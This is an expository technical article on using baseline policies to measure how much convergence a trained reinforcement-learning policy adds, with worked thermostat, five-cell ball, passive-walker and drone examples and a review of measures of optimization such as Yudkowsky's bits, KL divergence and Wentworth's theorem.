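# Baseline policies for measuring how much convergence a trained policy adds

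## What it means to credit a trained policy with convergence

In reinforcement learning and control engineering, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each observation. Training adjusts the rule to increase reward. A trained policy often brings its environment to the same small set of states from many different starting points. For example, a simulated robot ends up standing, or a cart ends up parked on the same spot. Some of this convergence may be due to the environment rather than the policy, since a marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom under almost any policy for nudging it. An analyst replaces the trained policy with a baseline policy to find out how much of the convergence would have happened anyway.

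### The thermostat and the room

A household thermostat has every part that the comparison needs. The room is the environment, its temperature is the state, and the thermometer reading is the observation. There are two actions, heater on and heater off. The policy turns the heater on below 20 °C and off at 20 °C or above. (Somebody wrote this policy by hand, but a trained neural network could sit in the same place.)

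Suppose that it is 8 °C outdoors, that the room loses a hundredth of its excess over the outdoor temperature each minute, and that a running heater adds 0.23 degrees a minute:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.01 · (8 − x(k)) + 0.23 · a(k)

Here x(k) is the temperature in minute k, and a(k) is 1 when the heater runs and 0 when it does not. A cold room warms until it crosses 20 °C, and a hot room cools until it crosses 20 °C. After that, the temperature keeps moving between about 19.9 and 20.1 °C.

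Policy and environment running together, each one's output being the other's input, form a closed loop. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, write the general case in one line. The environment is a function T that takes a state and an action to the next state, a deterministic policy is a function π from states to actions, and together they give

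s(k+1) = T(s(k), π(s(k)))

Once the policy π is fixed, the next state depends only on the current state. The policy and environment together form a single dynamical system, so we can ask where it goes in the long run.

The target set is the small set of states that the closed loop moves towards and stays in, such as 19.5 to 20.5 °C for the room. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop reaches the target set, which for this room includes every temperature. The loop's convergence score is the long-run fraction of time it spends in the target set, averaged over starting states, and is 1 for the thermostat.

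Unlike a thermostat, some controllers can stop acting once they have brought the system to the right state. *Attractor Selection in Nonlinear Energy Harvesting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a vibrating device that can settle into a large oscillation, which yields a lot of power, or into either of two small ones, which yield little. A learned controller pushes the device out of a small oscillation and towards the large one. Once the state lies in the large oscillation's basin, the device settles into that oscillation without further pushing. A policy that stopped acting at that point would score as well as one that continued, provided that nothing knocked the device out of the basin. The controller and the device both contribute to the convergence, and the score alone does not show how much each contributes.

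### A definition that gives no part a share

In an essay on the nature of optimization, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from a much broader basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations, which are outside changes to the state while the system runs. The heated room qualifies because its temperature recovers after a window is opened for five minutes and then closed. Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because moving one ball in mid-roll changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because the cap keeps the water in but a drop placed outside the bottle does not tend to return.

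Flint treats such systems as a whole rather than splitting them into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. He grants that a split is sometimes possible, as with a robot moving a vase, but a tree growing to its full height has no separate part that optimizes the rest. He compared looking for one to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Under his definition, the room with its thermostat converges, but the definition doesn't measure how much of that convergence is due to the thermostat.

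Flint did this deliberately, and it may well be right for his purposes, but it sets a low bar. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, a research post on the Alignment Forum, reads his optimizing system as in effect a dynamical system with an attractor, a set that draws in nearby trajectories. *Defining optimization*, a web page on the same research problem, accepts that very simple systems with attractors therefore count as optimizers, if boring ones. So the convergence of a trained policy's closed loop is, by itself, weak evidence about the policy.

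One of Flint's examples suggests a more informative approach. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball still ends up there from the same starting places. But if somebody builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint concluded that the system with the robot is more robust, which required comparing it with the system without the robot.

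### What "adding" a policy assumes

In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah turned this side-by-side comparison into a definition. He defined a task as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment makes the environment an optimizing system for that target set, and it performs better the faster the system converges and the more disturbance the system withstands. In reply, Flint used the same comparison to suggest that an AI system is aligned with a person if adding it to a situation where the person is already getting something done leaves the target set unchanged and affects only the speed or robustness of convergence.

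Shah's definition does assign something to a part, through the word "adding", which assumes a definite state of affairs before the object arrived. For a robot in a valley, that state was the valley, the ball and gravity. For a thermostat, it is less clear. If someone unscrews the thermostat from the wall, the heater may stay off and the room sink to 8 °C, or it may stay on and the room climb to 31 °C, depending on the wiring. The occupants may also start working the switch by hand.

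A trained policy π can't simply be removed to see what it adds, because the function T needs both a state and an action. Without an action there is no next state, and so no trajectory that could converge or fail to converge. An environment "without the policy" is therefore always an environment with some other rule for choosing actions. Doing nothing is one such rule and, like any other, it needs to be justified as a baseline.

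The choice of baseline can decide how much convergence a policy is credited with, even when the policy and its record stay the same. Consider the thermostat on a mild day, when it is 20 °C outdoors. If the baseline is a heater that is always off, the room drifts to 20 °C anyway, so the thermostat adds nothing in the long run. If the baseline is a heater that is always on, the room ends at 43 °C, so the thermostat gets full credit.

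People who try to measure optimization keep running into this gap. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post by mattmacdermott (2023) on the forum LessWrong, assumes a "default distribution" over outcomes, which it interprets as what one expects if one does not act or takes some default action. A footnote adds a third reading, what one expects before acting. The sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, likewise offers either the state of affairs before optimising or a counterfactual world without it. These readings can give very different baselines. If a room is at 25 °C on a winter afternoon when the thermostat first takes over, the state before acting is 25 °C, but the room would cool to 8 °C if the thermostat never acted. A commenter under the first post held that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem", which is only a slight exaggeration. Under *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization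 and Optimization*, a reader proposed judging how likely the target is with no agent present, or with an agent that acts at random. The reply was that the situation without the agent can be hard to specify, and that one would need a principled way to do so.

*The Optimization Toolbox*, a draft on LessWrong, defines a default without choosing a second policy. It notes that some systems improve by default, so it subtracts the average improvement over a set of starting states from each trajectory's improvement. The result shows which starting states led to more improvement than average, but not what the policy contributed, because both terms come from the same dynamics, which include the policy. The differences average exactly zero over those starting states, however good the policy is.

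### Replacing the policy and keeping the rest

We can measure how much convergence a trained policy adds by replacing it in the closed loop with a baseline policy, while keeping the environment, starting states and target set the same. We run both loops and compare how reliably each one reaches the target set and stays there. The trained policy's credit is its convergence score minus the baseline's, though there are other ways to turn the comparison into a number.

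Keeping the environment and the starting states unchanged takes ordinary experimental care. Choosing the target set takes more thought, because it determines what counts as help. One reader of Flint's essay illustrated this with a satellite in low orbit. If the target is the orbit, the thrusters earn credit for keeping the satellite there despite the disturbance from atmospheric drag. If the target is wreckage on the ground, drag brings the satellite down and the same thrusters lose credit because they hinder its fall.

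### Why the target has to come first

The comparison depends heavily on the target, so defining the target as wherever the trained policy takes the environment biases the result in that policy's favor.

Suppose training produces a broken policy that never switches the heater off, and on the winter day the room settles at 31 °C. An analyst who infers the target from this behaviour will set it at roughly 30.5 to 31.5 °C. The broken policy then scores 1 because the analyst based the target on its behaviour, while a permanently cold room and a working thermostat both score 0.

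The bias is general. Write C(π, S) for the convergence score of policy π on a target set S. Among all sets of some given size, let S_π be the one in which the trained policy's loop spends most of its time, and let S_b be the corresponding set for the baseline b. By the way these sets arise, C(π, S_π) is at least C(π, S_b), and C(b, S_π) is at most C(b, S_b). Subtracting gives

C(π, S_π) − C(b, S_π) ≥ C(π, S_b) − C(b, S_b)

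For any baseline, moving from the baseline's favourite set to the trained policy's favourite set can therefore raise the credit but never lower it. The trained policy may still lose if the baseline is even more concentrated in the same states, but the choice of target favours the trained policy. Scoring both policies on fresh runs removes the part of this advantage that was due to luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the trained policy's favourite set as the target.

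The same worry arises in other work on inferring goals from behaviour. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* gives the example of a rock, which maximises utility perfectly if its highest preference is to stay where it is. *Defining optimization* lists the general form among its difficult cases: for any trajectory, one can say the system was optimizing for that exact outcome. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observes that deriving a utility function from a system's typical behaviour, then using it to measure the system's optimisation, "gets a bit circular".

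MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, distinguish the two situations formally. They measure how much better assuming that a policy pursues a certain utility function predicts its actions than guessing uniformly at random does. If a mouse must choose between left and right and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its score for the goal of getting the cheese is 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards it. When the goal is unknown, they search a class of utility functions and keep the best fit, so the score is at least as high as it would be for any one function in the class. Their upper bound implies that a policy gets the maximum score if the class contains some function for which it is the unique optimum. Searching a class is a sensible way to test whether a policy looks as if it has some goal, but a poor way to measure how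 much the policy contributes to a result that somebody cares about.

Nasir and Zenati show how to use observed behaviour without circular reasoning. They find attractors from the trained policy's own runs, by simulating many trajectories from random starting positions and plotting where these end, but the goal region is part of the problem definition from the start. Any other dense cluster of final states counts as a spurious attractor. One of their metrics divides the summed density of the significant spurious peaks by the peak density in the goal region, so a policy that converges well on the wrong place scores badly.

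To credit a trained policy with convergence is to report how much more of its time the loop spends in a stated set of states with that policy than with the baseline. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states, and objects that both approaches assume goals that can be listed and specified in advance. This objection doesn't undermine the comparison, even if the target is the analyst's invention, because the comparison doesn't assume that the policy has the target as its goal. The resulting number is meaningful only for the chosen set and baseline.

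### The candidates

Five baselines are standard, and a sixth, the blind policy, isolates what observation adds. There is a separate dispute over whether any of them is better justified than the others.

- The no-op policy always takes the action designated as doing nothing, which for the heater is presumably "off".
- A constant-action policy takes one fixed action at every step, such as leaving the heater on.
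- The random policy draws a fresh action at every step, usually with equal probability for each.
- The untrained policy is the trained policy's network with the weights it had at initialisation.
- A frozen checkpoint is a copy of the policy that somebody saved partway through training and that no longer updates.
- A blind policy acts without regard to the state but may follow a schedule, like a timer that runs the heater for 12 evenly spread minutes in every 23 and so holds the room near 20 °C, with no thermometer, for as long as it stays 8 °C outdoors.

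## How the credit is calculated, with a five-cell example

These baselines get very different scores in an example small enough to work out by hand, a ball in a row of five cells. The cells are numbered 0 to 4, and the target set is cell 2 alone, which is the bottom of a dip. The ball rolls from cells 1 and 3 into cell 2 in one step. Cells 0 and 4 are flat, so the ball stays there until something pushes it.

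The policy observes which cell the ball is in and picks L, N or R, which adds −1, 0 or +1 to the ball's movement:

x(k+1) = x(k) + slope(x(k)) + a(k)

The ball cannot leave the row, so a push off either end has no effect. The next cell is therefore:

| Current cell | after L | after N | after R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

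In the three middle cells the action alone decides where the ball lands, which makes the long-run behaviour easy to read off.

### Scoring the policies

The trained policy plays R at cell 0, L at cell 4 and N everywhere else. From the left ledge, the ball goes to cell 1 and then cell 2. From the right ledge, it goes to cell 3 and then cell 2. Once in cell 2, it stays there. With five equally likely starting cells, the convergence score is 1.

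Under the no-op policy, which always plays N, a ball that starts in cell 1 or 3 rolls down the slope into cell 2, and a ball that starts in cell 2 stays there. A ball on a ledge never moves. Three of the five starts succeed, for a score of 0.6. Suppose we also have a checkpoint from training that has learned to leave the left ledge but not the right one. It succeeds from four starts and scores 0.8.

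The random policy plays each action with probability 1/3. The ball eventually leaves either ledge, and after that it is equally likely to land in cell 1, 2 or 3 at every step, so it spends a third of its time in the target, cell 2. Always playing L does worse, with zero long-run time in cell 2. The push cancels the slope at cell 1, so the ball stays there permanently, unless it started on the left ledge and never left. By symmetry, always playing R also gives zero long-run time in cell 2.

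The untrained policy's score depends on its initial weights. A simple stand-in treats every deterministic policy as equally likely, an assumption that *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls uniform policy sampling. With three actions in each of five cells, there are 243 such policies, and their mean score is 286/1215, or about 0.235.

### Subtracting the scores

The target is cell 2 throughout, so C(π) stands for the convergence score C(π, S). The credit against a baseline b is C(π) − C(b). The last column below gives the same comparison as a ratio on a logarithmic scale.

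| Baseline policy | Its score | Trained policy's credit | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen checkpoint | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| No-op | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.58 |
| Untrained (mean) | 0.235 | 0.765 | 2.09 |
| Constant L or constant R | 0 | 1 | infinite |

The same policy's credit runs from 0.2 to 1.

The numbers differ because the baselines fail in different ways. The no-op policy keeps the ball in cell 2 but cannot get it off a ledge, so the credit of 0.4 comes entirely from the two ledge starts. The random policy gets the ball off the ledges but cannot keep it in cell 2, so the credit of 0.667 comes equally from all five starts, including the one where the ball starts in the target. The no-op figure is more useful for checking whether training taught the policy to move the ball off a ledge, since the random figure mostly reflects the policy leaving a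 settled ball alone.

Other fields use the same subtraction. When several agents learn together from one shared reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* describes an existing remedy called difference rewards, which compares the shared reward with the reward the team would have received had one agent taken a default action instead. The default action serves as the baseline, and computing the comparison requires a simulator or an estimate of the reward function. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness by subtracting the return of a policy that acts uniformly at random from the agent's return, then dividing by the gain over random that the agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

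### Ratios, and answers in bits

The log ratio is log₂(C(π)/C(b)). One bit means the policy spent twice as long in the target as the baseline did, and two bits mean four times as long. The scale suits environments where the baseline rarely succeeds. If one policy raises the score from 0.001 to 0.01 and another raises it from 0.5 to 0.509, both gain 0.009 by subtraction, but the log ratios are 3.3 bits and 0.03 bits.

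The drawback of the log ratio is that its accuracy depends on how precisely the analyst knows the baseline's success rate, which may be very small. Suppose the baseline never reaches the target in 1,000 independent runs. The estimated log ratio is infinite, but the analyst can conclude only that the baseline's true success rate is probably below about 0.3 percent. If the trained policy always succeeds, a rate in that range gives a log ratio of at least 8.4 bits, with no upper limit. The difference in success rates varies much less, giving a credit between 0.997 and 1 over the same range.

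When the baseline scores exactly zero, as constant L does, the log ratio is infinite, and more runs will not change that. An infinite ratio shows only that the baseline never stays in the target, and a policy scoring 0.01 would get the same ratio as one scoring 1.

### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in bits. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and the probability of each outcome without optimization. The measure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the total probability of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. For example, if that total is one in four, the outcome counts for 2 bits.

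For the ball, the convergence score is the chance of finding it in cell 2 at a random moment, long after it starts in a random cell. If the only preference is for cell 2 over everything else, finding the ball there counts for −log₂ C(b) bits and finding it elsewhere counts for none. The trained policy always leaves the ball in cell 2, so it gets the full −log₂ C(b) bits, which equals the log ratio in the table.

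The two measures give different results for less reliable policies. A policy's average under Yudkowsky's measure is C(π) · (−log₂ C(b)), so the random policy, judged against itself, gets 1/3 × 1.58, or 0.53 bits. Its log ratio against itself is zero, as it should be. Yudkowsky's measure gives credit whenever the ball is in the target and takes none away when it is not, so even a policy identical to the baseline gets a positive score. That is a serious flaw in a measure of what a policy adds, but the measure was originally meant to quantify how surprising a result would be to someone who believed that nothing was optimizing.

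The essay also allows simple counting in place of default probabilities. Cell 2 is one of five cells, so the trained policy gets log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But counting doesn't account for the slope, so the no-op policy still gets an average credit of 0.6 × 2.32, or 1.39 bits.

Yudkowsky also suggests rating a plan by how rare such a good plan is among all possible plans. Of the 243 deterministic policies for the ball, 3 have a score of 1, which is 1 in 81, or 6.34 bits. All three play R at cell 0, N at cell 2 and L at cell 4, and they differ only in whether the ball reaches cell 2 from cells 1 and 3 directly or through the opposite cell. The log ratio with the average untrained policy gives 2.09 bits. Both figures use the same 243 policies, but the first measures how hard it would be to pick a perfect policy by luck, while the second measures how much more often the ball is in the target than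 under the average untrained policy.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P departs from a reference distribution R:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/R(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) gives the standard conventions, under which the divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and infinite exactly when some outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under R.

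P is the long-run distribution of the ball under the trained policy, and R is the distribution under a baseline. P puts all its probability on cell 2, so the sum has one term, log₂(1/C(b)), which equals the log ratio. Three measures give the same value for the trained policy because it never misses.

KL divergence, however, doesn't show whether a policy increases or reduces convergence. Suppose we count only whether each outcome is in the target. The no-op policy misses the target 40 percent of the time and constant L always misses it, so constant L's divergence from the no-op policy is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. The trained policy is always in the target, yet its divergence is lower, at 0.74 bits.

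MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has the same property, since a policy that does its best to minimise a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it. As a remedy, they mention making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than uniformly random behaviour. If we compare against the baseline instead of random behaviour, the same correction gives constant L a score of −1.32 bits and leaves the trained policy's score at 0.74 bits.

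### Wentworth's theorem

The divergence can also be calculated over a policy's actions instead of the ball's position. John Wentworth proved a theorem connecting the two, which he summarised by saying that bits of optimization can only be lost over a distance.

In his setting, an optimizer produces an output A, which influences a variable M₁, which influences M₂, and so on. The reference case changes the distribution of A but keeps the mechanism at every later stage the same. The number of bits at a stage is the KL divergence of its actual distribution from its reference distribution. In one of his examples, a marble could be in any of 16 slots, and tilting the box confines it to 4 of them, which is two bits.

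The proof expands the divergence for two neighbouring stages, taken jointly, in two ways. Going forwards, it equals the divergence at Mᵢ plus the expected divergence of Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ, and the second term is zero because the mechanism is the same in both cases. Going backwards, it equals the divergence at Mᵢ₊₁ plus the expected divergence of Mᵢ given Mᵢ₊₁, which cannot be negative. Equating the two expansions gives

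D at Mᵢ₊₁ ≤ D at Mᵢ

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart (*Fano's inequality for random variables*, 2017).

In a closed loop, each action affects the ball's position, and that position affects the next action. A lemma in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) covers this case. For two policies in the same environment, the divergence between their trajectories equals the expected sum, over steps, of the divergence between their action probabilities. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel. Since the ball's final position is part of the trajectory, its divergence cannot exceed that sum.

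With the random policy as reference, each action of the trained policy contributes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because a fixed choice replaces an even choice among three. Ten steps contribute 15.8 bits, but the ball's position afterward carries only 1.60 bits. Most of the difference is lost in the middle cells, where the latest action alone decides where the ball lands, so earlier choices don't affect its position. Constant L's actions also total 15.8 bits over ten steps, yet it never keeps the ball in the target. The theorem limits how much convergence a given number of action bits can produce, but it does not guarantee any.

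### When the reference always takes one action

Wentworth's proof works for any reference distribution. He lists several, including uniformly random outputs and the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and adds that they have different interpretations. The discussion of his proof showed how much they differ. One reader imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second, or 36 million in an hour, and concluded that anything a perfect player could bring about in that hour must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2 to the power 36 million.

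Another commenter, tgbrooks, objected that this assumes random key presses when nobody is playing. In most games, no keys are pressed when there is no player. Under that baseline, even a single press has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite.

The same effect occurs in the ball example. The trained policy plays R at cell 0, which the no-op policy never does, so the divergence between their actions is infinite, but the divergence between the resulting positions is 0.74 bits. Wentworth's inequality holds, but it gives only an infinite upper bound on the position divergence. With constant L as the reference, the position divergence is infinite too, because the ball's long-run distribution under constant L gives cell 2 zero probability.

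Letting the no-op policy take each of the other two actions 1 percent of the time makes the divergence per step finite, but it also raises the baseline's score from 0.6 to 0.98, because a ball on a ledge eventually gets pushed inwards and never returns. The trained policy's credit drops from 0.4 to 0.02. Making these actions rarer only delays the push, and the long-run credit gets even closer to zero.

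### What survives a change of baseline

Suppose an analyst replaces baseline b with baseline b′ and keeps the environment, starting states and target the same. For any policy π, the credit changes by

[C(π) − C(b′)] − [C(π) − C(b)] = C(b) − C(b′)

C(π) cancels, so changing the baseline moves every policy's credit by the same amount. The ranking of policies and the gap between any two of them stay the same. The trained policy beats the checkpoint by 0.2 under every baseline in the table. Log ratios behave the same way as long as both baselines score above zero, with every policy's log ratio moving by log₂(C(b)/C(b′)).

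A baseline is needed to measure how much a policy adds, but not to decide which of two policies converges better in one environment. The choice of baseline can change even the sign of the credit. For example, suppose a badly trained policy matches the good one except that it plays L at cell 2. The ball then moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever, and the policy scores 0.5. Its credit is +0.17 against the random policy and −0.1 against the no-op policy.

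The choice of baseline can also change which environment shows the larger credit. Suppose the row is flat, so that the ball moves only when pushed, and training produces a policy that brings the ball to cell 2 from everywhere except cell 4, where it plays N. This policy scores 0.8. The no-op policy scores 0.2 because the ball stays where it started, and the random policy also scores 0.2 because the ball wanders evenly over all five cells. The trained policy's credit is therefore 0.6 against either baseline. On the sloped row, the credit was 0.4 against no-op and 0.667 against random, so training added more on the flat row if the baseline is no-op, but more on the sloped row if it is random. This happens because changing the baseline shifts all credits within an environment by the same amount, but that amount differs between the two environments.

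Dividing by a quantity that varies between agents can also change their ranking. Suppose one agent earns 7.5 where full use of its abilities would earn 10, and another earns 4 where full use would earn 5. Under the formula of Everitt and colleagues, their scores are 0.75 and 0.8 if the baseline earns 0, but 0.64 and 0.5 if it earns 3.

Changing the baseline doesn't change how Yudkowsky's measure ranks policies when the only distinction is between hitting and missing the target, provided that the baseline's score is neither 0 nor 1. In that case, the change multiplies every policy's average by the same positive number. With a finer preference ordering, the rankings can change. Suppose cell 2 is best, cells 1 and 3 are second best, and the ledges are worst. With the no-op policy as the baseline, constant L averages 0.59 bits and the no-op policy itself averages 0.44. With the random policy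 as the baseline, constant L averages 0 bits and the no-op policy averages 0.95. Constant L gets no credit there because a random policy always ends up in the middle three cells.

For KL divergence, replacing the reference R with R′ changes a policy's value by

D(P‖R′) − D(P‖R) = Σ P(x) · log₂(R(x)/R′(x))

Here P does not cancel. The shift depends on where each policy spends its time, so policies' scores shift by different amounts and their ranking can change. If the credit counts only whether the ball is in the target, constant L scores higher than the trained policy when the reference is no-op, with 1.32 bits to 0.74. When the reference is the random policy, the trained policy scores higher, with 1.58 bits to 0.58.

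Making the divergence negative for policies that score below the baseline fixes the ranking in this two-outcome case. The divergence grows as a policy's score moves away from the baseline's in either direction, so the signed version increases with the score for any baseline score strictly between 0 and 1. With more than two outcomes, the fix fails because the divergence also depends on which cells the ball occupies when it is outside the target.

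### Which conditions a measure can meet

The post *Optimisation Measures* sets out in advance the conditions a good measure should meet. The measure should vary continuously with the default distribution p over outcomes, the distribution that an action leads to, and the utility function. Multiplying the utility function by a positive number or adding a constant should not change the score, since neither changes the preferences the function represents. An action that leaves expected utility at its default level should score zero, and higher expected utility should always mean a higher score. The measure should also be linear, so an action that leads to one distribution with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ should score the weighted average of the two distributions' scores.

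The post proved that any measure satisfying all of these has the form

(expected utility under the action − expected utility under p) / s

where s is a positive scale that may depend on p and on the utility function but not on the action. With a utility of 1 in the target and 0 outside it, and s set to 1, this is exactly C(π) − C(b). The plain difference passes every condition.

This was a problem for the post, whose last, informal condition was that a measure should be interesting and not weird, in the way that Shannon's information is more than a restatement of probability. A rescaled difference in expected utility hardly meets that condition. The post called its result moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting the formal conditions would be interesting, though it allowed that some clever choice of s might still produce one. Being uninteresting is not a serious flaw in a measure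 used to credit a policy with convergence.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a nonlinear alternative, which measures the smallest departure from the default distribution, in KL divergence, that would achieve a result at least as good. He puts the default distribution first in the divergence, so the value is infinite when the other distribution gives zero probability to an outcome the default can produce, rather than the reverse. Against constant L, the checkpoint's value is a finite 2.32 bits. The trained policy never misses, so its value is infinite against every baseline in the table, and the measure cannot show that the no-op policy comes closer to matching it than the random policy does.

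A reader of the post questioned a different condition, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint should count as less optimization than getting a menial job if the robbery is harder to pull off but pays less. One reply was that people may want to credit only useful optimization. Difficulty is reasonable to measure, but credit for convergence depends on how much more time the ball spends in cell 2, so a difficult manoeuvre that leaves it on a ledge earns no credit.

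The theorem requires that higher expected utility mean a higher score. Any measure that meets this condition ranks actions by expected utility under every default distribution, which is why the difference and Garrabrant's measure keep their rankings when the baseline changes. None of the conditions restricts the default distribution p, so the theorem applies whether p comes from the no-op policy, with its score of 0.6, or from constant L, with its score of 0.

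## Doing nothing, or holding one action fixed

When the no-op policy replaces the trained one, any convergence that remains comes from the environment, as does the ball's score of 0.6 in the five-cell row. Some machines converge almost entirely on their own, and others don't converge at all without control.

### Walking without power

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine with no motor or controller. Its stiff legs swing from a pin joint at the hip and end in curved feet. McGeer started it by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait that depended on the slope. On a slope of 2.5 percent it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

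He explained the effect with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls from spoke to spoke. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel keeps only a fraction η of its speed. Between impacts, the slope adds a fixed amount G to the square of the speed. If E(k) is the squared speed at the start of step k, then

E(k+1) = η² · (E(k) + G)

A wheel that rolls too fast loses more energy at each impact than it gains from the slope, and one that rolls too slowly loses less than it gains. As long as the wheel is fast enough to get over each spoke, the gap between E and its steady value shrinks to η² of its size with each step. On level ground G is zero, so the wheel slows to a stop. For the walking machine on the 2.5 percent slope, McGeer calculated that a small error in speed shrinks to 0.70 of its size with each step, so ten steps remove about 97 percent of it.

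An inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a rod that pivots at its base, behaves in the opposite way. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. If the rod is a metre long and starts at rest one degree from vertical, it reaches 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. When the target is the upright position, the no-op policy scores 0 and a policy that keeps the pendulum balanced gets full credit.

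McGeer pointed out that the leg a passive walker stands on is an inverted pendulum. It topples forward during every step, and the other foot lands before the leg has fallen far. So checking whether a system's parts are stable doesn't establish whether the system converges unaided. An analyst has to run the whole system with the controller idle.

McGeer's machine had no actions to choose from, but later engineers added motors to the design. *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot at MIT whose controller reads the angle and angular velocity of the body and sets target angles for the ankle motors. Before learning, every output was zero, and the robot walked stably down a ramp but ran out of energy on level ground. After learning, it walked on level ground and recovered from most disturbances,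 sometimes within one step. If the target is steady walking and each run starts close to a normal stride, a policy that walks reliably on both surfaces, when compared with the no-op policy, gets almost no credit on the ramp and almost full credit on level ground.

Starting close to a normal stride matters. The same team built a robot at Cornell that adds little more than an ankle push-off to passive walking. At its best, it walked in only about 30 percent of attempts, and the failed launches came from poorly matched starting conditions. Averaging over a wide range of starting positions, most of which end in a fall, lowers the no-op policy's score even on a ramp where the gait is stable.

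Collins, Ruina and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), that researchers study passive walkers to learn what computers and motors do in robots by learning what can be done without them. This is the best reason to use a no-op baseline. But with zero outputs, the MIT robot still used its motors to hold its ankles in place.

### What zero means

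In the MIT robot, a controller output of zero set a target angle, so the motors pushed back whenever the robot's weight would have bent the ankles. If the controller had set torques instead, zero would have left the ankles limp, and the robot might not have walked at all.

The same difference appears in a robot arm that holds a 2 kg weight straight out, half a metre from the shoulder. The motor must supply about 9.8 newton-metres of torque to keep the arm level. If the action is a torque, the no-op policy applies none and the arm drops. If the action is a change in the arm's commanded position, the no-op policy leaves that position unchanged, and the motor's built-in controller supplies the torque. Suppose the arm starts level and the target set consists of nearly level positions. A trained policy that keeps the arm level then gets a credit of 1 with the first encoding and 0 with the second.

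Switching from torque to position commands also gives the baseline some feedback. The built-in controller measures the joint angle and corrects it, so the arm returns to level after a push even though the no-op policy observes nothing. This baseline is reasonable if the analyst wants to know what training added to a robot that came with a position controller. To measure how much the whole control system contributes, the baseline should exclude the built-in controller.

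A simpler change of encoding only moves the zero. A 1 kg drone needs about 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover. If the action is the thrust, the no-op policy drops the drone. If the action is the thrust above or below 9.8 newtons, the no-op policy can hold it up. In general, let a′ = a − c for any constant action c, and rewrite the environment and the trained policy to match:

T′(s, a′) = T(s, a′ + c)  and  π′(s) = π(s) − c

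Then T′(s, π′(s)) = T(s, π(s)), so the trained policy produces the same trajectories and gets the same convergence score as before. But the action labelled zero is now the one previously labelled c. Since c can be any constant action, relabelling can turn any constant-action policy into the no-op policy.

How much this changes the credit depends on where the runs start. Suppose there is no wind or tilting, and the target is a height between 4.5 and 5.5 metres. If every run starts at rest at 5 metres, zero thrust scores 0 and hover thrust scores 1. If the runs start at rest at heights spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres, hover thrust scores only 0.1, because it keeps the drone at its starting height.

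Relabelling can also happen by accident. The ball's actions L, N and R stand for −1, 0 and +1, but software often numbers actions from zero, which would make them 0, 1 and 2. An analyst who assumes action 0 means doing nothing would then use constant L as the baseline, and the trained policy's credit would rise from 0.4 to 1. Some environments have no idle action. In CartPole, a widely used simulation of an inverted pendulum on a cart, the policy must push the cart left or right at every step.

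A physical description of the baseline, such as "zero thrust" or "hover thrust", identifies the policy the analyst ran more clearly than "no-op" does. People can still dispute whether an idle agent is equivalent to no agent.

### Trying every constant action

Subtracting a constant from every action changes which action is labeled zero, but not the set of constant actions. An analyst can therefore run every constant action instead of choosing a zero. The result then depends on whether the baseline is an arbitrary constant action or the best one.

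Suppose the thermostat's on/off switch is replaced by a dial with 18 settings, numbered 0 to 17, where setting k runs the heater at k/17 of full power. When it is 8 °C outdoors, a room with the dial fixed at k settles at

8 + 23 · k/17 °C

Only setting 9 reaches the target range of 19.5 to 20.5 °C, giving 20.2 °C. Setting 8 gives 18.8 °C and setting 10 gives 21.5 °C. Setting 9 scores 1, and the other 17 constant actions score 0. The thermostat's credit is therefore 1 against the no-op policy (heater off), 0.94 against the average constant action, and 0 against the best.

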